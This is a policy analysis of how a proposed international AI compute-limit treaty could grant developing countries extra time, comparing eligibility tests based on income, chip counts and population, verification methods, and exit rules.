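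The bans' computing thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, and nobody can say in advance how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose a figure slightly below what developers used for leading models in August 2025, to leave room for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that figure by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so a treaty could not stop people from using them. The draft instead limits further training of any older model to 10²³ FLOP.

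The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a fast, low-precision number format at half its rated speed. At that rate, 16 of them would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where oversight begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. In the more precise format common in training, and at 40% of rated speed, both would take two and a half times as long. Scher and colleagues also wanted a number that hobbyists would not exceed by accident and that inspectors had some chance of enforcing.

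An earlier draft was much stricter. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed regulating training above 10²¹ FLOP and holding a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to revise the figure. A single H100 could reach that limit in about 12 days.

### What the drafts offer developing countries

Scher and colleagues give developing countries no extra time. Every party would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. Each party would have to update its register at least every 90 days. It would also need a national agency that stays in contact with AI researchers and penalises those who do banned work.

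The members of the draft's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay for the central technical body that coordinates inspections, which spares poorer countries that cost. But they would not pay for other countries' national agencies, whereas the Multilateral Fund does pay for countries' ozone offices.

Scher and colleagues describe a staged timetable as an alternative to the single deadline. Countries would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. A country that had only small clusters would get more time without anyone having to decide whether it was developing. The delay would end automatically and apply only to the less dangerous clusters. Scher and colleagues warn that the delay would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

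The proposal also outlines a longer path to a full agreement, in which the most powerful countries act first. The United States and China would first exchange information about their largest systems. Other countries would start with voluntary reports on their data centres and accept binding limits only later.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chip export quotas that take account of "safety, geopolitical, and developmental considerations", so a country's level of development could affect how many chips it may buy. They give no formula for converting development into a quota. They add that countries with weak regulators may need foreign money or technical help to keep track of their chips.

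The treaty outline by Scholefield and colleagues does not give developing countries later compliance dates either. Their review does cover some forms of help, including regional AI safety institutes for states that lack their own experts. It also covers proposals for a framework convention, which would start with general duties and add specific ones in later protocols. The climate convention began this way, but it already contained the lists of countries on which Kyoto's binding limits were later based. An AI framework convention could avoid setting such lists at the start by leaving any classification of countries to the protocols.

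One part of Scher and colleagues' draft would put countries without a chip industry at a disadvantage. Sales of AI chips between parties would normally go ahead, but every transfer of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build factories and then withdraw. Even a developing country that had complied for years would need permission from these two leading AI powers to start making its own chips.

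### Four ways to count a country's computing power

A national test could count the chips located in a country, the chips its companies own, the computing its users rent or run anywhere in the world, or its largest training run. These measures can produce very different results. Suppose a US company owns a data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents in a Gulf state of 11 million people. It rents 10,000 of the chips to a French developer, 6,000 to Indian companies and 4,000 to local users. The French developer uses its 10,000 chips for about 12 days to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

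| What the test counts | Gulf state | United States | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips its companies own | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips its users rent or run | 4,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Largest training run | 10²⁵ FLOP, if the place of training decides | None | 10²⁵ FLOP, if the developer's home decides | None |

With a limit of one chip per 1,000 people, the Gulf state would lose its extra time only if the test counted chips by location. It would have 1.8 chips per 1,000 people by location, 0.36 by use and none by ownership.

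Counting computing power by location makes sense when the duty is to register or inspect data centres, because the host government can send in inspectors or cut off the electricity, and its customs officers see the chips arrive. But a foreign company's investment could then end the host country's grace period, even if local people used only a fifth of the chips.

Ownership is easy to change. The US company could sell the data centre to a local partner and rent it back. This would move 20,000 chips from one country's total to another's, even though the same customers kept using them. The US government also has less direct control over the data centre than the host government, because US officials cannot enter a building in the Gulf without permission.

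Counting use comes closest to measuring who benefits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud providers already record which type of chip each customer uses and for how many hours, because they need this for billing. But a provider cannot see what its customers rent from its competitors. A developer could also rent through a subsidiary in another country, so the provider would need to know who ultimately controlled each customer.

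The size of a country's largest training run is the most direct measure of the danger that training limits address, but it is a poor test of status. The country in the example could go from no large run to one of 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days, and it would lose its extra time only after the model existed.

Scher and colleagues' draft requires each party to prevent illegal training by anyone within its jurisdiction, so more than one government can be responsible for the same training run. The Gulf state would have to stop an illegal run in the data centre, and France would have to stop its own developer from carrying it out. The same applies to restricted research, for example when a company in one country employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

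An eligibility rule could likewise measure computing power differently for each duty. It could count the chips located in a country for the duty to declare and inspect data centres, and the computing power used by the country's own developers for the duty to license training. The Gulf state might then get extra time to set up a licensing office, since it has few developers of its own, but it would have to declare the data centre as soon as everyone else.

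### Totals and shares of the world's chips

A country's total computing power is the best indication of what someone could train there if the chips worked together. The total isn't adjusted for population, so a limit that leaves a small state plenty of room could be very tight for a large one.

A country's share of the world's chips measures how much it adds to a global total, as its share of the world's catch does in the fisheries agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a limit of 0.1% would be about 20,000 chips.

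The fisheries threshold stays roughly the same in tonnes from year to year because the world's catch changes slowly. But if the world's stock of chips doubled, a limit of 0.1% of that stock would let a country add another 20,000 chips without losing its extra time. Other countries' purchases would not make those chips any less dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from hidden chips depends on their number, not their share of the world's total.

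### One chip for every 1,000 people

A line modelled on the Montreal Protocol would compare a country's H100-equivalents, *C*, with its population, *N*, and grant extra time if

*C* / *N* < 1 / 1,000.

A state of 11 million people, about the population of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), would qualify with fewer than 11,000 chips, and a state of 1.45 billion, about the population of India, would qualify with fewer than 1.45 million. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, buying enough chips to reach these limits would cost roughly $340 million for the small state and $45 billion for the large one, for the chips alone.

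Drafters would also have to define population. About nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreign nationals, so a test that counted only citizens would reduce the country's limit from about 11,000 chips to little more than 1,000.

If each of the 20.2 million chips counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, the world has about 2.5 for every 1,000 people. A limit of one per 1,000 people is well below that average, whereas the ozone limit of 0.3 kilograms per person was about 30% above the corresponding world average. Most countries would probably still qualify, because so many of the chips are in the United States and China.

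The Montreal Protocol could use a per-person limit because damage from CFCs adds up, and a kilogram does the same harm wherever someone releases it. If every country stays below 0.3 kilograms per person, total consumption stays below 0.3 kilograms times the world's population. The same reasoning applies to some effects of AI, such as data centres' electricity use or the volume of automated fraud. These grow with the number of people and chips involved, largely regardless of whether the chips are in one building or a hundred.

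Training a dangerous model is different because the danger depends on how many chips one developer can use together. About 130 H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Under a limit of one chip per 1,000 people, any country with more than about 130,000 people, which is nearly every country, could have that many and keep its extra time. If all their permitted chips worked together at the same efficiency, the state of 11 million could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 25 hours and the state of 1.45 billion in about 12 minutes.

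The test works better if the ban is set at 10²⁷ FLOP, as in *A Narrow Path*. Reaching that in 90 days would take about 130,000 chips, so only a country with more than 130 million people could have enough while staying below the line. About ten countries are that large, including China.

The argument for a per-person limit is that computing power benefits people, so a country with more people has a claim to more of it. Chips run software for translation, medicine and teaching. If every country had the same limit of 50,000 chips, the state of 11 million could have about 4.5 chips per 1,000 people, roughly 130 times as many as the state of 1.45 billion, which could have about 0.03. India and China made a similar argument at the WTO when they compared farm support per farmer instead of national totals.

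That is a good argument for letting populous countries have more chips, but not for exempting them from reporting those chips. A treaty could allocate chips by population and still require every country to declare each large cluster. Scher and colleagues' draft lets parties buy chips and run existing AI models on them as long as inspectors can monitor their use. India could have 1.45 million chips on those terms and still report them from the start.

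### The US export tiers of January 2025

The United States has already sorted almost every country by how many AI chips it could import. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule with three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies, including South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Germany, could import advanced chips with few restrictions.
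- Most other countries, including Singapore, all six Gulf states, India, Israel and Poland, had a national cap.
- China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places, most of them under US arms embargoes, could import almost none.

The cap for the middle tier was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A government could double it by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap. A trusted company based in a middle-tier country could also apply for its own allowance, which would rise to about 320,000 chips over two years.

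A US cloud company with the highest level of approval could put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, provided that it kept at least half in the United States. These chips did not count towards the host country's cap, so the American owner of the data centre in the earlier example could have used its own allowance instead of the Gulf state's cap.

The tiers reflected how much the US government trusted each country to keep the chips away from China, and neither income nor population changed the basic cap. Qatar, with about three million people, had the same cap as India, and Singapore had the same cap as Kenya. South Korea was in the top tier even though it still receives developing-country treatment under the ozone and climate regimes.

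The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It later decided on large chip sales to the Gulf case by case, and in November 2025 it approved sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

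One government wrote the rule and the governments it restricted had no say, so it is weak evidence of what countries would accept in a treaty. It does show that a country that controls the supply of chips can move others between groups without their consent, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol have not managed in 30 years. But the tiers depended on one administration's policy and lasted only four months.

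### Better algorithms and faster chips

Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP could produce in a little over four years what takes 10²⁴ today. To remain equally strict after four years, a limit of one chip per 1,000 people would have to fall to one per 81,000, which would allow the state of 11 million only about 136 chips.

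Algorithms can also improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually unless research into algorithms is limited.

Ansari reports that the computation used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. As chips get faster and cheaper, more countries will exceed any fixed number of H100-equivalents, even if they are no closer to the leading developers than before. Countries that are still behind would therefore lose developing-country status under a fixed threshold, which would also become too loose as a measure of danger.

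Negotiators could revise the limits, but frequent changes would make it hard for governments to plan. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit when a model needed less computation than before to reach the same score on standard tests of ability.

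Revising a safety limit every few months would make sense, but a government cannot hire inspectors or plan a law around a status that might change that quickly. An agreement could update its safety limits whenever necessary but review countries' eligibility every three years, as the UN does for least developed countries.

### Splitting and moving clusters

A developer could try to escape a cluster limit by dividing its chips into small groups. Scher and colleagues' draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, work on the same job or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second. It also limits their combined memory and bans research into training methods that would work across scattered sites.

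A national total removes the benefit of splitting a cluster within one country but creates a reason to spread chips across several countries. A company could put 10,000 chips in each of six countries of 11 million people, and all six would stay below one chip per 1,000 people. If one developer rented all 60,000 chips, none of the national totals would show it.

Copying the Montreal Protocol's use of yearly figures would create another loophole, because chips, unlike CFCs, are not used up and can be moved between countries. If the test used a yearly average, the state of 11 million could host 43,000 chips for three months and none for the rest of the year and still qualify. In those three months, the chips could perform more than 300 times the computation that Scher and colleagues would allow in a training run. The test should use the highest number of chips in the country at any time during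 the year. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a party would also have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer of chips and wait for approval.

Some developers could evade training limits without moving anything. Ansari mentions splitting a job between cloud providers, continuing to train an existing model, and distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a more capable one. In each case, the largest declared run could understate the total computing used to produce the finished model.

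### Who could check the count

The public data are much better on who owns chips than on where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. The data centres it has identified hold 15%, although it looked only for large ones. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

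These gaps would matter most for small countries. The limit for a country of 11 million people is 11,000 chips, or about 0.05% of the world's stock, so an error too small to notice in the global figures could change that country's status.

Governments have not yet built an independent check on reported computing power. Ansari finds that the EU's AI Act, the US executive order of 2023 (which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025) and Britain's voluntary scheme all rely on developers or cloud companies to report their own figures. In a treaty with a national threshold, a government just above the line would have a reason to find mistakes in its data, as Jordan did under the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement could copy the protocol's rule that a correction does not change a country's classification for that year.

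Inspectors could look for undeclared data centres from above, but only large ones stand out. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling equipment large enough to see in satellite images. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that identifies data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. Inspectors could probably detect the small state's 11,000 chips if they were all in one building, but not if they were spread across 11.

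Counting new chips as they leave the factory would be easier. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Monitors at those companies could record each chip and follow it to its first buyer. They could not find chips already sold, so the first national counts would depend heavily on what governments and companies declared.

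Meters built into the chips could eventually measure how the chips are used. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough data centres. Until then, cloud providers' records are the most practical source of information on chip use. Software can already recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work.

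Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China the largest role in verification. Inspectors from both would have to approve every training run above 10²² FLOP in person, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. This may be necessary for the two rivals to trust the agreement, but it would be a poor way to decide which countries get extra time, because each could favour its allies or exploit its knowledge of other countries' data centres.

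Scholefield and colleagues suggest that inspections by an international institution could reduce suspicion between states. For an eligibility test, such an institution could compare chipmakers' delivery records, the host government's register and cloud providers' bills. It could then publish each country's total and allow time for objections before the classification took effect. This would work best for countries that buy their chips openly. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might succeed in hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

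## The same countries under each rule

South Korea, Singapore, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, China, India, Brazil and Kenya all have developing-country treatment in the ozone, climate and trade regimes, although income per person is 37 times higher in Singapore than in Kenya. The United States has it in none of the three. The table also lists each country's income and the AI chips operating on its territory, because an AI agreement could sort countries by either.

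| Country | Ozone | Climate | WTO | GNI per capita | Operating chips (H100-equivalents) | Chips per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-Article 5 | Annex I and II | Developed | $88,810 | 11–15 million | 33–44 |
| South Korea | Article 5 | Non-Annex I | Developing, no new claims | $37,880 | At least 33,000 | At least 0.6 |
| Singapore | Article 5 | Non-Annex I | Developing, no new claims | $81,760 | At least 2,000 | At least 0.3 |
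| UAE | Article 5 | Non-Annex I | Developing | $51,550 | None listed | Unknown |
| Saudi Arabia | Article 5 | Non-Annex I | Developing | $36,070 | At least 2,800 | At least 0.08 |
| China | Article 5 | Non-Annex I | Developing, no new claims | $14,230 | 1–3 million | 0.7–2.1 |
| India | Article 5 | Non-Annex I | Developing | $2,760 | At least 10,500 | At least 0.007 |
| Brazil | Article 5 | Non-Annex I | Developing | $10,550 | None listed | Unknown |
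| Kenya | Article 5 | Non-Annex I | Developing | $2,200 | None listed | Unknown |

The incomes are World Bank figures for 2025, except the UAE's, which is for 2024. "No new claims" marks WTO members that have promised not to seek special treatment in new negotiations. Brazil made the same promise in 2019 but may have taken it back.

### Where the chip figures come from

The American and Chinese figures are shares of an estimated world total. That total passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten cite a later count of 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%. But Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) warn in *GPU Clusters* that the database behind those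 shares covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

China's share could be much lower than 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts it at about 5%, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* implies a total in between, at about two million. It gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, which is about a third of the country's total. The share also depends on the unit. Measured by electricity use, it is 11.5%, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

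For the other countries, the best public source is State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which lists Nvidia chips at named sites up to 1 October 2026. The table converts them to H100 equivalents using Epoch AI's figures, which count a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, as about 2.3 H100s and the related GB200 and GB300 as about 2.5. The index leaves out other makers' chips and cloud companies that do not publish their numbers, so its totals are minimums. Singapore's total covers only its national supercomputers. South Korea's total is the sum of four companies' clusters, yet *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says the country has no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

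Rankings that include planned data centres are of little use for this purpose. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the world total reported the following January. Many announced chips also arrive late or not at all. According to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), just under 5% of the GB200 and GB300 chips in known projects were running in mid-2026, and roughly 80% were only announced.

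Still, a few projects would change the table if companies completed them:

| Project | Status | H100-equivalents | Country's chips per 1,000 people afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, by G42 and US partners including OpenAI | First 35,000 chips being installed | 88,000 | 8 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia, first phase | Planned | 45,000 | 1.4 |
| South Korea's national and industrial programme | Announced | Up to 600,000 | Up to 12 |
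| Yotta and NxtGen, two Indian cloud companies | Announced | 60,000 | 0.05 |
| Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, one-gigawatt site | Planned for 2027 | 1.1 million | 0.8 |

### Who would get extra time

The comparison below uses the World Bank's current high-income line of $14,375, a limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents in total, and a limit of one H100-equivalent per 1,000 people. The 50,000 limit is close to the national cap in the US export rule of January 2025, but it is only an illustration because no draft treaty proposes a national limit.

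| Rule | Extra time | No extra time | Chip data too poor to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied ozone status, climate lists or self-designation | Everyone except the United States | United States | None |
| Income of $14,375 or less | China, India, Brazil, Kenya | United States, South Korea, Singapore, UAE, Saudi Arabia | None |
| Fewer than 50,000 chips | Brazil, Kenya | United States, China | South Korea, Singapore, UAE, Saudi Arabia, India |
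| Fewer than one chip per 1,000 people | India, Brazil, Kenya | United States | South Korea, Singapore, UAE, Saudi Arabia, China |
| Low income and fewer than 50,000 chips | Brazil, Kenya | United States, South Korea, Singapore, UAE, Saudi Arabia, China | India |
| Low income and fewer than one chip per 1,000 people | India, Brazil, Kenya | United States, South Korea, Singapore, UAE, Saudi Arabia | China |
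| Low income or fewer than 50,000 chips | China, India, Brazil, Kenya | United States | South Korea, Singapore, UAE, Saudi Arabia |

The first row assumes that every government entitled to declare itself developing would do so. South Korea, Singapore and China might hold back, but their promises cover only the WTO. Negotiators could also write a new fixed list that denied extra time only to the United States and China. That would be defensible in 2026, but the parties would probably need the UAE's agreement to add it later.

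The income line classifies every country clearly, but China's classification could easily change because its income is only $145 below the line. If China's income in dollars grows even slightly faster than the line, China will cross it in July 2027, when the World Bank next updates its groups. The treaty would also have to specify whether a country's income or the Bank's classification determines its status. Turkey and Argentina both have incomes above $14,375, but the Bank keeps them in the lower group because high inflation distorts the conversion into dollars.

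The two tests based on chips alone cannot classify South Korea, Singapore, the UAE or Saudi Arabia, the countries whose old status is most disputed. South Korea's listed chips total two-thirds of the 50,000 threshold, and one large undisclosed cluster would put it over. Singapore's limit under the per-person test is about 6,100 chips, so another 4,100 in commercial data centres would be enough to reach it. China's limit is about 1.4 million, well within the range of estimates of how many chips it has.

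### Rich states that still count as developing

The UAE and Saudi Arabia would get extra time under all three status rules but not under the income line, which correctly reflects their ability to pay. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, reports that Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion and that one gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $10–20 billion. Governments that can finance data centres on this scale can also pay for inspectors, and can hire them from abroad if they lack their own.

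Extra time for the UAE could also attract companies that want to avoid the treaty. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States about $550 million in lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The United States and the UAE rank highest of the ten countries in the model, but a one-year delay drops the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If a treaty's licensing rules delayed American projects by a year but exempted the UAE and India, companies would have a strong reason to build there instead.

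War could reduce that advantage. Iran has attacked US-operated data centres in the Gulf since February 2026, and an eighteen-month delay moves the UAE down to fourth in the model. But a grace period should not depend on how the war goes, and the UAE was the fastest place to build before the war began.

Counting chips by location would miss much of what Gulf governments own. Alexander writes that the Kuwait Investment Authority and MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, belong to the group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator with five gigawatts of capacity. Kuwait itself has little data-centre capacity. An agreement that gave Kuwait extra time to inspect data centres at home would do almost no harm to other parties, because the United States would inspect Aligned's data centres.

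A test based only on computing power might give South Korea extra time now and take it away within a year or two, because the country's big programme is still mostly at the planning stage. South Korea does not need the extra time, since it has an income of nearly $38,000 per person and a large chip industry.

### Large countries with low incomes

India is the hardest country to classify. Its income is a fifth of the high-income line, and it has fewer than one listed chip per 100,000 people. But if Reliance finishes its planned site, the site's roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in around 11 days. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set the threshold for their training ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. Even with that site, India would still pass the income and per-person tests. A limit of 50,000 chips would exclude it long before the site was finished, probably as soon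 as Yotta's next cluster starts running.

Brazil could reach a similar position, since Europe 2031 lists plans for sites of 1.5 and 1 gigawatts there. At the same ratio of chips to power as Reliance's site, they would hold about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 13 per 1,000 people. Brazil would therefore fail a per-person test. India has almost seven times as many people, so it would pass the same test even after completing a site that could train a model above the limit.

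An income test would give China extra time, even though China has the second-largest stock of chips in the world. Its chips seem to be less concentrated than America's. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. That is still nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. The United States would have little reason to sign an agreement on training limits without China.

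Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, group India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia together because of their capabilities and their wish for autonomy in technology and regulation. No income test would produce this grouping, because the UAE's income per person is 19 times India's. Cai and Guan contrast India, Brazil and the UAE with Fiji and the Caribbean states, and recommend phased rules for countries that lack capacity. A poor country can still have a government able to regulate data centres. If India had a reporting duty, the number of sites and companies to cover would be a bigger problem than a shortage of engineers.

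### Combining income and computing power

Requiring both a low income and fewer than 50,000 chips gives the most sensible result of the rules compared here. It excludes China and the four rich states with old developing-country status, and it will soon exclude India. Brazil and Kenya keep their extra time until they reach 50,000 chips.

The combination also needs less data. Income already excludes South Korea, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so they can be classified without an exact chip count. Even the lowest estimate for China is 20 times the limit. Among the nine countries, only India's status depends on a better count.

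Joining the same two tests with "or" would undo most of this. China would get extra time because of its income, and the four rich states could get it by keeping their chip count low or poorly documented. That might make the rule easier to negotiate.

Replacing the total with a per-person limit would help India but hurt small countries. Firebird, a company in Armenia, began operating 6,144 B200s there in August 2026. These equal about 14,000 H100s, or nearly five for every 1,000 Armenians, so under a per-person limit this one data centre would end Armenia's extra time. Armenia would keep its extra time under a total limit of 50,000. That seems reasonable for training inspectors but less so for declaring the data centre itself, whose chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three months at full use.

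Malaysia shows a gap in the combined rule. Its income of $12,380 is below the line. The Compute Index reports that Aolani, a cloud company there, rents to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and expects to have more than 48,000 chips in early 2027. If those chips are H100s, they alone would leave Malaysia just under the limit, but B200s would count as about 110,000 H100s and put it over. Until inspectors know which chips Aolani has, Malaysia can claim extra time while a large Chinese developer uses them.

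### Extra time for reports but not for the largest training runs

The classification of Armenia and Malaysia would matter less if the agreement gave extra time for some duties and none for others. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes a similar kind of treaty. Binding rules would apply everywhere to systems that are trained with compute above a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and show capabilities well beyond earlier models. Below that level, countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports, and make their own rules on everything else. He compares this to bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system and left most other banking rules to each country.

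Stauffacher's plan hardly needs an eligibility rule, because the duties that a poor country would find burdensome are voluntary. But a training limit needs some compulsory reporting behind it. A version with both could look like this:

| Duty | Who gets extra time |
|---|---|
| Keeping within the limit on the largest training runs | Nobody |
| Declaring any cluster of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents and admitting inspectors | Nobody |
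| Registering smaller clusters | Countries with a low income and fewer than 50,000 chips |
| Running a national inspection office | The same countries, with foreign inspectors covering large sites until the office opens |

The two immediate duties would require almost nothing of Kenya, since it has no listed cluster of any size. Armenia would have to declare one site. India would have to declare Yotta's and Reliance's sites when they start, but could take longer to register small clusters in universities and companies while it stayed under 50,000 chips. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Singapore and China would have to meet every duty from the first day.

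The cut-off of 10,000 H100-equivalents works only if the limit on training is high. At full use, that many would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a single cluster below the cut-off would be a slow way to break a limit set there. They would need only about 28 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft begins, so inspectors enforcing that ban would also need to know about much smaller clusters. Negotiators who want the stricter limit would have to drop the delay in registering small clusters and offer money and staff instead.

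### The objection that latecomers could never catch up

A limit that binds every country from the same day favours those whose companies already have leading models. American and Chinese companies trained theirs before the limit existed, but an Indian or Brazilian company that trained a similar model a few years later would be breaking the law. The ozone and climate regimes, by contrast, left developing countries room to increase their CFC use and their emissions. Stauffacher, who supports a universal limit, warns that most governments will refuse it if the countries with the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

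One reply is that the limit also stops the leaders. Companies in India could keep improving until they reached it, while companies in the United States could not go beyond it, so the gap would shrink. This is true for future models, but the objection still applies to existing models above the limit, which would give their owners a lasting advantage unless the treaty restricted their use or required the owners to share access.

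An exemption would also do little for the countries with the best claim to one. A developer needs about 13,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁶ FLOP within 90 days. Stargate UAE's first chips could reach that total in 13 days and Humain's first phase in 26, while Yotta's 8,192 H100s would need almost five months. Kenya could not reach it at all. For several years, the exemption would therefore mostly benefit rich states, a few Indian companies and foreign developers who rented chips from them.

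Stauffacher proposes offering access in return for the limit. He thinks that adapting open models to local languages, farming and health care gives a country most of the benefit of training a new one at a fraction of the cost. He also proposes regional computing centres and public funding for open models, such as Switzerland's Apertus. But he cites the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a bad precedent. It promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up weapons, and many of them think the nuclear powers did not deliver enough. An AI treaty could reduce the risk of a similar failure by requiring the money and computing time to arrive before the poorer countries' reporting duties begin.

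Access to someone else's computers is still worth less than owning them. Stauffacher describes how the June 2026 attacks on Gulf data centres disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the war. A government with this in mind will want chips at home. The split by duty allows that because it does not limit how many chips a country may own. It only restricts what a developer may train and requires large clusters to be declared.

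The case for refusing exemptions therefore depends on setting the limit at the point where models become dangerous. If models just above 10²⁶ FLOP turn out mostly harmless and very useful, latecomers will have given up something valuable for little gain in safety. Stauffacher wants the UN's scientific panel on AI to review the threshold at fixed intervals. That is better than leaving it to the United States and China, because the countries harmed by an outdated limit would have some way to get it raised.

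### A ten-year delay in computing terms

The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay would be far too long for AI. Several measures of growth are available, and they give very different results when extended over ten years:

| Measure | Recent or expected pace | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | Doubles every 7 months | 145,000-fold |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | Doubles every 9 months | 10,000-fold |
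| Power capacity of the largest data centre | Doubles every 10 months | 4,000-fold |
| World AI capacity in gigawatts | 12-fold by 2031, then 25% a year | Nearly 40-fold |

The two rates for the largest data centre are from Epoch AI, and the rate for supercomputers is from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2025. The last row is based on Europe 2031's forecast that world capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031, and on the assumption that growth continues at the forecast's 2031 rate after that.

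The steepest trends cannot last for ten years. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 megawatts, and 4,000 times that is roughly the entire generating capacity of the United States. Europe 2031 expects growth to slow from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because manufacturers cannot get enough of the machines that make advanced chips. Even so, its forecast implies that a country keeping pace with the world would end a ten-year grace period with almost 40 times its starting capacity, and newer chips would do more work per gigawatt.

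The ozone delay also capped consumption, which limited the extra damage. An AI grace period should have a cap too, and 50,000 chips can serve as both the entry test and the cap.

### A worked exit rule

Under the aid donors' rule, a country leaves only after three consecutive years above the line. This would be far too slow for chips. A country whose stock started at the limit and doubled every nine months would have 16 times the limit after three years. A three-year average would be better but still misleading, since at that rate the average is only about a third of the current figure.

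Averaging makes sense for income. Sri Lanka moved up an income group in July 2026 with $35 per person to spare, four years after its economy came close to collapse. The World Bank describes the crossing as narrow. A country in that position should not lose extra time because of one good year.

An exit rule should therefore treat income and chips differently:

- **Income.** The agreement's secretariat tests it every three years, using the average of the last three. A country above the line gets 12 months' notice.
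- **Chips.** Governments update the count every 90 days, as in Scher and colleagues' draft. The highest count decides, with no averaging.
- **Notice for new sites.** A planned site enters the count once it has both official approval and an order for chips. If it would take the country over 50,000, 12 months' notice starts on that day, and the extra time ends when the notice runs out or the chips start running, whichever is earlier.
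- **Renewal.** A country still below both lines at the three-year review keeps its extra time automatically. The parties review the lines themselves at the same meeting.

The 12-month notice would normally expire before a new data centre opened. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, and two to three years in most of the countries they studied. A company that put chips into an existing building could be faster, so the extra time must also end when the chips start running.

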